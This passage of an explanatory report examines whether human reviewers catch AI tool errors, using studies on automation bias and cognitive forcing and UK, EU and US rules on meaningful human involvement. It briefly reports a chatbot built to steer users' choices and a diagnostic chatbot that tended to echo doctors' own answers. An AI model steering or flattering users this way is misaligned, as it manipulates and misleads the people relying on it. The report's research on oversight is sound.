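This notice gives an error rate for the kind of claim on the screen, the likely mistake, and where to look for it. It also gives the caseworker time to check. If wrongly suspending payments does nine times as much harm as wrongly continuing them, as in the earlier example, a 30% chance of error is a good reason not to suspend until someone has checked the claim.

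If caseworkers follow the notice every time, and the file or the claimant always reveals the truth, they will catch six of the ten wrong suspensions. This will take an extra 200 minutes for every 100 recommendations. Checking 20 files chosen at random would take the same time and catch two. If caseworkers follow the notice only half the time, they will catch about three. The realistic figure is probably closer to three than to six, since many of Vicente and Matute's participants did not even glance at the sample.

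The better notice will not help with the four errors among the other 80 recommendations. It could make them harder to catch if caseworkers assume that a claim without a notice is safe. The notice also depends on the tool finding the right reason for its recommendation. The experiments described here did not test a notice like this one, so the office should first try it with some caseworkers and compare their decisions with those of the others. The comparison should count both the correct suspensions they reject and the wrong ones they accept.

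The figure of 3 in 10 needs to come from a large enough review. If the office had examined only 20 deposit claims and found six errors, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 10% to 50%. With 240 claims and 72 errors, the range narrows to about 24% to 36%. The figure will also go out of date. Once the supplier updates the tool to recognise loan repayments, a notice that still reads "3 in 10" will lead caseworkers to doubt good recommendations. The Wisconsin court foresaw this problem and asked for its cautions to be updated regularly as new evidence appeared.

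## Making reviewers judge before they see the answer

Even a well-written notice appears beside the recommendation, so the caseworker already knows the tool's conclusion when reading the file. An office can instead change the order of the work so that the caseworker has to think about the claim before accepting an answer. Procedures that do this are called cognitive forcing, an idea from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments.

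Forensic laboratories have a similar procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first studies the evidence least likely to bias their judgment and records a view before receiving the rest. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) recommends an expanded version for psychiatric assessments in legal cases.

### Four ways to hold back the answer

| Procedure | In the benefits office | How it should limit anchoring |
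|---|---|---|
| Decide first | The caseworker records a decision, then sees the recommendation | The caseworker starts from their own view of the file |
| Delay | The recommendation appears after 30 seconds | The caseworker has time to form a view |
| Evidence without a recommendation | The screen lists evidence for and against undeclared income | There is no answer to stay close to |
| Blind second reader | A colleague decides the claim without seeing the tool's output or the first decision | The tool's answer cannot influence the colleague |

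Caseworkers who decide first may still anchor on an answer, but it will be their own instead of the tool's. This helps when their first answer was right and does harm when the tool's answer was right.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the suggestion. The table shows how well each group found the ingredient.

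| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people who had no AI still did much better on those pictures. Overall accuracy did not improve, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%. The three forcing procedures had similar results, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to waiting half a minute.

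Participants rated the forcing procedures as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, although those differences could be due to chance. People who trusted and preferred a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. If an office lets staff choose their preferred design, they may therefore choose the one with which they catch the fewest errors.

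The procedures may also work better for some people than others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites this experiment as evidence that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefit more from cognitive forcing, but the results are mixed. On the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement, only those people clearly improved when the AI was wrong. But at finding the ingredient, they gained 21 percentage points and everyone else gained 17.

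Extra effort does not always help. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. Those who got no warning went along with it in 71.7% of decisions. A warning at the moment of steering cut this to 53.7%. But when people also had to write a reply to the warning, there was no detectable improvement over no warning. Each group had only 30 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Replying to a warning is also different from judging the options independently.

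### Evidence without a recommendation

A recommendation can change how people decide without changing how often they are right. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a particular theme linked some of the words in 16-word puzzles. A simulated AI was right 70% of the time. One group had no AI. Three saw its recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group had a hypothesis-driven display, which let them explore the evidence and its uncertainty but gave no recommendation.

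All five groups were about equally accurate, but people who saw a recommendation accepted a theme on weaker evidence. Their standard of proof (*c*, as in the face-matching experiment) was 0.19 lower than without AI when they saw only the recommendation, and 0.34 lower when they also saw an explanation. With the hypothesis-driven display it was 0.09 lower, which could be due to chance. Knowing more about such puzzles made people better at telling true themes from false ones but did not protect them from this shift.

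Someone with a *d′* of 1 who applied the same standard as the group without AI would accept about 5% of false themes and 25% of true ones. After the largest shift in that standard, they would accept about 9% of false themes, nearly twice as many, and 37% of true ones.

Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias because an employer who measured only accuracy would miss it. But people without AI were so cautious that they overlooked many true themes, and the lower standard made errors more balanced. The difference between the hypothesis-driven display and the plain recommendation is small and may be due to chance. The display took longer to use, 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9.

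An experiment on emergency calls gives stronger evidence for leaving out the recommendation. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended an action, both groups sent the police more often to African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased.

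Making people think harder about a biased recommendation may be less effective. *AI Watchdog* cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, also on mental health emergencies, in which cognitive forcing did not reduce the AI's influence on biased decisions. Under the more successful approach, a benefits tool could display "three cash deposits, payer unknown" instead of "suspend payments".

### Specialists who decide first

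Professionals may respond differently from online volunteers because they have their own ways of working. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and the other eight had to record their own before seeing it.

The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Crossing that threshold raised the chance that radiologists would report the finding by 24 percentage points if they saw the flags immediately, and by 11 points if they decided first. Deciding first therefore weakened the influence of the flags, whether the AI was right or wrong. On findings that experts seldom dispute, radiologists who decided first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% of the time, compared with 62% for the others) but less often when it was right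 (94%, compared with 96%). Since the AI was usually right, the two groups' overall accuracy was almost the same (90% and 91%).

The radiologists who decided first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. Both groups spent about 190 seconds on each X-ray.

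In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) also found no overall benefit from deciding first. They gave 70 US doctors written cases and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw its analysis first scored 85%, while those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but the group that saw the AI first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Deciding first added about a minute to cases that took more than ten minutes, or a minute and a half among doctors who followed the instructions fully.

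In the trial, doctors who decided first pasted their answers into the chatbot, which tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the chatbot's output 48% of the time when the chatbot had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A caseworker should therefore keep their own decision out of the chat until the tool has answered.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

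The AI performed about equally well throughout these trials. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested what happens when the AI gets worse. In their trial, 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal after reading that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing.

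The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 90% for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, then 50%, and finally 0%. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong. Half the physicians saw the AI's answer before hearing the recording. The others classified the sound first and could then change their answer.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, physicians who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. That gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so on its own it could be chance. But the two groups' results also changed differently over the four blocks, and chance would not easily explain that difference. The researchers had expected deciding first to help.

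In their initial answers, the physicians who decided first identified the problem by ear about as accurately as before, but they then abandoned right answers for the AI's wrong ones. They lost confidence in their own judgment faster than they lost trust in the AI. After the experiment, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

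A sensible physician could make this mistake. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, with unrelated errors. When they disagree about whether a sound is normal, one of them must be right. The physician would put the chance that it is the AI at

(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) ≈ 89%

If the AI's accuracy has really fallen to 50%, the chance is only 25%. A physician who decides first learns that they disagree with the AI but not who is wrong, and if they believe the advertised accuracy, they will usually assume the mistake is their own. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively offer a similar explanation.

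A malfunctioning AI is usually not wrong every time in practice. The AI's accuracy also fell in the same order for everyone, and the mismatched pictures appeared just as accuracy reached zero, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the pictures from that of the falling accuracy.

### Why the results differ

Deciding first can help only if the reviewer can spot the error without the AI. People in the meal experiment could often find the right ingredient by looking at the plate, and a caseworker who reads the sister's letter can see that a deposit was a loan repayment. But the online workers who predicted reoffending did little better than chance without a score, so their first decisions would mostly have been guesses.

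Reviewers must also know when to keep their first answer. The radiologists kept nearly all of theirs, while the physicians gave up too many. This difference may have more to do with what each group read about the AI than with experience. The radiologists' instructions cautioned that the AI's confidence figures might not be true probabilities, while the physicians read that it was 96% accurate. The radiologists did have more experience, with a median of nine years in the job when almost half of the physicians had none, but experience made no difference to the results within the heart-sound trial.

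A reviewer's first answer can also affect which advice they believe. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's advice more when it matched their own judgment. A caseworker who starts with a prejudiced view may become more certain of it if the AI's advice reflects the same prejudice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the right rating 19.8% of the time and very experienced readers 45.5%. When the suggestion was correct, both groups gave the right rating about 80% of the time. Less experienced staff therefore have the most to gain from judging a case before they see the AI's answer, provided they can do the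 task without help.

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice is less attractive when time is short. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on AI for medical emergencies, cites an experiment suggesting that people in a hurry may get a better balance of speed and accuracy if they see the advice first. In another experiment it cites, people who had already decided were more likely to accept the AI's advice when they had longer to consider it, so a rushed caseworker who decides first may keep that answer.

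### A decide-first review of one benefits claim

The table applies the procedure to the claimant whose sister was repaying a loan. The times are invented, and an office should replace them with its own.

| Step | What the caseworker does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Reads the bank records and letters, with the tool's score, summary and recommendation hidden | 8 |
| Decide | Records a decision, the fact behind it and what would change it | 2 |
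| Compare | Opens the recommendation and its links to the evidence | 1 |
| Resolve | If the two disagree, checks the documents on which they differ | 5, if needed |
| Record | Records the final decision and, if it changed, the reason | 1 |

In the second step, the caseworker might write: "Continue payments. The sister's letter says the deposits are loan repayments. I would reconsider if there were no sign that the claimant ever lent her money." The screen then locks this entry and shows the tool's recommendation to suspend payments because of three cash deposits. The caseworker already knew about the deposits, so the recommendation gives little reason to change the decision.

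Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues for recording what would have changed a decision, because otherwise an outsider may be unable to tell the decision from a rubber stamp. The paper is about supervising AI agents and offers illustrations rather than experiments. In the benefits office, the record also gives the caseworker something to check when the tool disagrees, which the physicians listening to heart sounds did not have. None of these studies tested whether such a record stops people from abandoning right answers, and it could also make them defend wrong ones.

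The review takes 12 minutes when the caseworker and the tool agree and 17 when they disagree, so it averages 13.5 minutes if they disagree on three claims in ten. If an ordinary review takes six minutes, the office would need about six more hours a week for its 50 claims. Most of that time goes on reading the file, which a proper review would require anyway.

Caseworkers can also infer the recommendation from other information. If the queue contains only claims that score above 70, they know it before they open a file. Including the random sample of lower-scoring claims described earlier would make them less certain, but only if the sample were large enough. An AI-written summary that emphasizes the deposits can also reveal the recommendation, so the caseworker should read the original documents first.

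### Adding a blind second reader

A second reader who never sees the tool's answer can't abandon a right answer in favor of it. Suppose the tool recommends 100 suspensions, ten of them wrong, and the first caseworker catches five of the ten. That leaves 95 suspensions, five of them wrong. A blind second reader who judges 80% of files correctly will disagree with four of the five wrong suspensions and 18 of the 90 right ones. A third person then has to settle 22 disputes to find four mistakes.

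At ten minutes a file, the second reading takes almost 16 hours, or about four hours for each mistake found, before counting the third person's time. The time per mistake could be higher, because a confusing file may mislead both readers. Four hours is a lot to spend on correcting a small overpayment, but not on correcting an asylum refusal that could send someone back to danger. An office without time to read every file twice could automatically send disagreements with the tool to a second reader, since the radiologists in Fogliato's study were less inclined to ask for a second opinion when they had decided before seeing the AI's answer. This would still miss wrong recommendations that the caseworker accepted.

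### When deciding first is worth the time

Deciding first can make people reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. As before, *q* is the chance that a recommendation is wrong, and *A* and *R* are the harms of accepting a wrong one and rejecting a right one. Let *g* be the rise in correct decisions when the tool is wrong, and *k* the fall in correct decisions when it is right. Leaving aside the cost of time, deciding first reduces harm when

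*q* × *g* × *A* > (1 − *q*) × *k* × *R*

In the meal experiment, cognitive forcing had a *g* of 0.19 and a *k* of roughly 0.05. If caseworkers responded in the same way to a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, cognitive forcing would reduce harm only if a wrong acceptance were more than about 2.4 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. A wrongful suspension that is nine times as harmful is well above that threshold. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, caseworkers would do better to see the recommendation first.

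Making reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer suits decisions that can seriously harm someone, provided the file contains enough evidence for a trained person to judge and reviewers have time to read it. It is a poor choice for emergencies and for predictions on which people do little better than chance.

If, to save time, the benefits office hid only recommendations to suspend payments, caseworkers would soon learn that a hidden recommendation means "suspend". So the office would also have to hide a random share of the recommendations to continue payments.

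## What the law requires of the human reviewer

A caseworker who records a decision before seeing the tool's recommendation also leaves evidence that a person made the decision. That evidence matters because European and UK data protection law has special rules for decisions that affect people's rights and are made by a machine alone. These rules also apply when a person only approves the machine's decision.

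### Deciding or only approving

In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect, and automatically turning down an online credit application has a similarly significant one.

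In 2017, the EU's data protection authorities issued guidelines under which a decision counts as "solely" automated unless human involvement is meaningful and "not a token review". If "solely" were taken literally, an office could avoid it by paying someone to click "accept". The UK, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has now written a similar test into its own version. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

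The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 report on recruitment, describes involvement as meaningful if a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Involvement is not meaningful if the person applies the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate. Because the first description concerns what reviewers are able to do and the second what they actually do, a caseworker with full authority who never opens the file could fit both. The ICO's examples show that it would treat the decision in that case as automated.

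| | A person decided | A person only approved |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Article 22 does not apply | The decision is unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consented |
| UK, since 5 February 2026 | Articles 22A to 22D do not apply | The decision is lawful with safeguards, but stricter limits apply if it uses sensitive data, such as health records |

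Other laws, including those against discrimination, apply in either case.

The UK safeguards require an organisation to tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a person review it if they ask. EU law gives people similar rights when a decision relies on a contract or consent. This human intervention comes after the decision, whereas meaningful involvement must come before it takes effect.

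The ICO describes the UK reform as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The reform does not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

UK organisations still lack final guidance on the new rules. The ICO published a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March, and the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that the final version was due in the summer. The Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

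British police follow parallel rules in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which define a solely automated decision in the same way. If telling a suspect about such a decision would prejudice an investigation, the police need not provide the usual safeguards, but a person must be meaningfully involved in reconsidering the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The suspect may not know that this reconsideration took place and so cannot complain if the officer only glanced at the file. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that specify which kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement.

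### When a score counts as the decision

A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a person signs off on it. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to lenders. Rijo explains that, under the ruling, a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives it "draws strongly" on it. Both credit agencies and the lenders who use their scores can therefore be responsible under Article 22. By the same reasoning, the supplier of a benefits tool might be making automated decisions if caseworkers nearly always follow the tool's scores.

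Counting how often they agree with the tool would not settle the question. Suppose the tool and a caseworker each judge 95% of claims correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Even if the caseworker never saw the score, they would agree on

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

of claims. An agreement rate of 90% could therefore come from a careful caseworker or from one who accepts most recommendations unread. The manager's log of opened documents would be better evidence.

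People who challenge a decision also need to know how the system reached it. In February 2025, the same court ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must put its case to a court or regulator rather than refuse to answer. Eric Loomis had no such right in Wisconsin, where the scoring method remained secret even from the judges.

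In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for breaching Article 22, after complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked.

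*Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in Uber's driver suspensions. Uber has appealed and says its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). As it stands, the decision gives little guidance on how much a reviewer must do, because the authority found that nobody had reviewed the suspensions.

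### Applicants rejected at a glance

The ICO's work on recruitment deals with the harder case, in which a person takes part but may not actually make the decision. It drew on discussions with more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most believed their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand.

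In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks each applicant red, amber or green and lets the manager read the applicant's answers. The manager was trained to review every score, but concentrates on green applicants, looks at some amber ones, and only glances at red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button.

The same vacancy can therefore involve both kinds of decision, because a successful applicant gets a real assessment while an unsuccessful one is rejected automatically. An employer who checks only how managers chose the people they hired would miss the automated rejections. The ICO also rejects the argument that choosing the tool's criteria counts as human involvement in the decision. The people who chose the criteria did so long before anyone applied, so they could not have considered a particular applicant.

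The ICO contrasts this case with a recruiter who reads every applicant's scores and answers, consults other evidence such as CVs, and then decides on each person. This counts as meaningful involvement, but it takes time.

Suppose a manager has two hours to review 600 applications, or 12 seconds for each. If the tool marks 60 applicants green and the manager spends 90 seconds on each of them, half an hour remains for the other 540, or about three seconds each. Spending three minutes on every applicant would take 30 hours.

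The ICO says employers can lawfully either make sure that a person meaningfully considers every applicant, or accept that some rejections are automated and provide the safeguards. The second option may be more useful than a hurried review. If 27 of the 540 rejected applicants (5%) asked for a person to look again, and each review took ten minutes, the manager would need four and a half hours. Those 27 would get a proper review instead of a three-second glance, but the other 513 would get no human review. The people who ask may also not be the ones the tool treated unfairly.

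The ICO cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

### What a real review needs

The ICO's test requires the reviewer to have authority, competence and a chance to act before the decision takes effect. Green found that under policies calling for "meaningful" oversight, reviewers are also expected to understand how the algorithm works and to consider all the relevant information. Neither list includes time for the review, but a reviewer without it cannot make much use of the rest.

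| What the reviewer needs | In the benefits office | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The caseworker can reject a recommendation to suspend payments | Managers question every override but never an acceptance |
| Time | The office sets its workload by how long it takes to read a file | A daily target that caseworkers can meet only by accepting |
| Information | The caseworker has the bank records, the claimant's letters and an explanation of the score | The screen shows only a summary |
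| Competence | The caseworker knows the benefit rules and the tool's common mistakes | Training covers only how to use the software |
| A chance to act first | Payments continue until the caseworker decides | The system suspends payments and the caseworker checks a week later |

Even when an organisation provides all five conditions, reviewers may give up right answers, as the physicians listening to heart sounds did. The conditions make a real review possible, but testing is needed to establish whether reviewers carry one out.

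Time is often the hardest of the five to provide. In October 2026, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Agencies that turn to AI because they are short of staff will also be short of people to check it. If an office counts the hours the tool saves but not the hours caseworkers need for review, it will overestimate how much time the tool saves.

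### The duty to enable awareness of automation bias

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as well as the decisions made with them. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable those people "to remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence.

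In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the AI Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only one it names, although reviewers can have others, such as confirmation bias.

They also point out that the duty to make awareness of automation bias possible falls on the provider, although the bias occurs in the deployer's office, where managers decide how many cases each person reviews. The provider can put a clear warning on the screen but cannot stop the deployer from allowing 12 seconds per application. The deployer has no matching duty to make reviewers aware of the bias.

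The duty would also be hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, a regulator would need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, but many cases have no clear right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable.

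Awareness is also a limited goal, because the experiments on warnings showed that people can know an AI is unreliable and still follow it. A provider who met this duty with a general notice might change few decisions.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists in Annex III. These include employment, education, law enforcement, migration, justice and access to essential services. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

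According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system on the EU market before 2 December 2027 falls under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an old hiring tool without these duties, while a benefits office with a tool of the same age would have until 2030. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to both.

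The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. They now have to help staff develop that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Federal agencies and California

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22. For federal agencies, White House memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 currently sets minimum requirements for "high-impact" AI. Agencies must test such systems before using them, monitor them and provide human oversight. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, they had 365 days, until April 2026, to document their compliance. The National Law Review adds that they must train staff, offer people remedies or appeals, and stop using high-impact systems that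 do not meet the requirements.

According to a summary by FairNow, a company that sells AI compliance software, the memorandum classes an AI system as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, safety or access to services. This raises much the same problem as "solely" in Europe, since an agency can avoid the stricter requirements by concluding that its tool only supports a person's decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office told agencies in August 2026 that AI tools that help evaluate job applicants are probably not high-impact. The ICO's findings are a reason for caution, because most of the British employers also thought their tools only supported decisions.

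Agencies can also waive the requirements, but they must publish the waivers. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's own AI policy, including its bans on certain uses. The department's work includes immigration enforcement, where a wrong decision can be very hard to reverse.

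The memorandum does not bind private employers or state courts. California's privacy regulator completed the state's own rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in 2025. Rijo reports that the duties under these rules begin on 1 January 2027, so there is no record yet of how businesses carry them out.

### How a summary can shape an asylum decision

All these tests are easiest to apply to a tool that gives a score or recommendation. A tool that only summarises the evidence can also influence a decision, and the reviewer may find that influence harder to notice.

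The UK Home Office uses two such tools in asylum cases. One summarises what applicants said in their interviews, and the other searches for information about the countries they fled and writes an answer. Neither recommends granting or refusing asylum. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a 2026 legal opinion commissioned by the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, argues that both tools may still filter out facts that matter to the decision.

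Suppose an applicant says that police detained her in her home town, and again after she moved to another city. The summary mentions only the first detention. The official looks up the second city, finds no general danger there, and concludes that she could live there safely. The official weighed the case and had full authority to grant asylum, so a person made the decision, but without considering the second detention, which would have changed it.

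In the Home Office's pilot, 9% of the interview summaries were inaccurate, but the published figures do not show how serious the errors were or how the Home Office defined them. For the country tool, the Home Office reported only that 5% of users were not confident in the tool's accuracy. That figure measures trust, so users who wrongly trusted the tool would make it look more accurate than it is.

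The opinion found that the interview summaries lacked links to the original passages, which would have made the summaries easier to check. It also found no clear guidance telling officials to read all the original material. An official who did read it would catch more mistakes but lose much of the time the summary was supposed to save. The Home Office introduced the tools for efficiency, so it has to decide how much of that saving to give up for accuracy.

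Applicants are the most likely to notice that a summary has left out a detention, but the lawyers understood that the Home Office did not show applicants the summaries or tell them that it used AI. The lawyers think this secrecy is probably unlawful because it is unfair to applicants, a view they base on general principles of public law rather than the rules on automated decisions. Those principles also require officials to consider relevant evidence and not to rely on important factual mistakes. The lawyers were arguing a campaign group's case, and their opinion is not a court ruling, but it shows how a human decision can still be unlawful because of what the AI left out.

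The simplest improvement would be to show applicants the summary before the decision and ask for corrections. Many would need a translation and enough time to respond. Linking each sentence of the summary to the interview transcript would also help the official, although most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment ignored such links.

### Whether oversight rules protect flawed tools

Green thinks that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies from around the world on oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised the reviewer's discretion, and only seven required human involvement to be meaningful.

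He argues that reviewers will not provide the protection that the policies assume, because most research suggests that people cannot reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes. He also argues that their presence makes a faulty tool seem safe, so an agency can adopt it without fixing it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, the child-welfare department argued that its screening tool would have few harmful effects because staff were willing to use their own judgment. When something goes wrong, an agency and its supplier can blame the official who accepted the recommendation.

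Rules limited to solely automated decisions also tend to miss the algorithms that cause most public concern, because these usually have a human reviewer already. They give other organisations a reason to add a superficial reviewer. The UK has since made this harder by writing "meaningful" human involvement into the law, but the ICO's findings suggest that many employers still treat a reviewer's click as a human decision.

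The research is more mixed than Green suggests in the first step of the argument. Allegheny County's staff overrode many of the tool's errors, as Green acknowledges. Reviewers in other studies caught mistakes when they had useful information or could check the answer easily. But the results vary too much for an agency to assume its own reviewers will catch errors.

Green would let agencies use algorithms with human oversight, but an agency would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed this report and approved it through a democratic process. An agency should not use a tool that violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, however many people review its output.

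Suppose the benefits office tested its tool and found that caseworkers caught only two of every ten wrong suspensions. Under Green's proposal, the office could no longer claim that human review was a sufficient safeguard. It would have to improve the tool or the review, or go without the tool. The burden of proof would fall on the office rather than on claimants who have already lost their payments. But public approval would not always protect people, because voters might support a harsh tool that affects an unpopular group.

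Defenders of human review often value it for reasons other than accuracy. Green cites Binns, who argued in 2020 that justice for individuals requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context. Green also cites research showing that people find it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. Rijo says Article 22 is meant to keep a person answerable for decisions that change lives. An applicant can ask an official for reasons, and a court or manager can correct the official's mistakes.

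These arguments support giving people a real hearing more than they support just having a manager sign off on the decision. A manager who rejects someone in three seconds has not treated that person with much dignity and cannot give reasons beyond the score. Holding that manager responsible could also be unfair if the employer set the workload and chose the tool.

The case for appeals is stronger, because the person affected can supply missing facts. Most experiments on deference test reviewers who have only the AI's output and a file. At an appeal, the benefits claimant could explain that her sister was repaying a loan, so the caseworker would not have to find the mistake alone. Green objects that people must ask for such a review after the harm has begun, and many lack the knowledge or means to do so. The office could partly meet this objection by telling claimants about the recommendation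 and continuing their payments until they have had a chance to respond.

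## Testing whether human review catches errors

Green would require an office to show that its reviewers catch errors before counting their review as a safeguard. Many employers would find this hard. Participants in the ICO's discussions about automated hiring said a key challenge was showing that human involvement was not tokenistic. The benefits office could collect the evidence during its ordinary work if it counts the right things.

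### Why a high agreement rate can mislead

Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no answers on 1,000 claims and gets 900 right. Caseworkers accept most of its answers, both right and wrong.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| AI wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The caseworkers accepted 70 of the tool's 100 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 70%, and rejected 20 of its 900 right answers, an under-reliance rate of about 2.2%. A manager who saw only the agreement rate, 950/1,000 = 95%, might think all is well. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer produces the right one, so the final accuracy is (880 + 30)/1,000 = 91%. The tool alone would have scored 90%. Reviewing the 1,000 claims added one percentage point because the caseworkers corrected 30 mistakes but made 20 new ones.

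A perfect caseworker would agree with this tool 90% of the time, so an office that rewarded agreement would favor a caseworker who agreed 100% of the time without opening a file.

### Skill at spotting errors and readiness to reject

Caseworkers may miss errors because they cannot recognise them, or because they want a lot of evidence before rejecting an output. The signal detection measures from the face-matching experiment can separate these reasons. In these measures, *H* is the share of wrong outputs that caseworkers reject (0.30), and *F* is the share of correct outputs that they reject (0.022).

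d′ = z(H) − z(F) = −0.52 + 2.01 ≈ 1.49

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2 = (0.52 + 2.01)/2 ≈ 1.27

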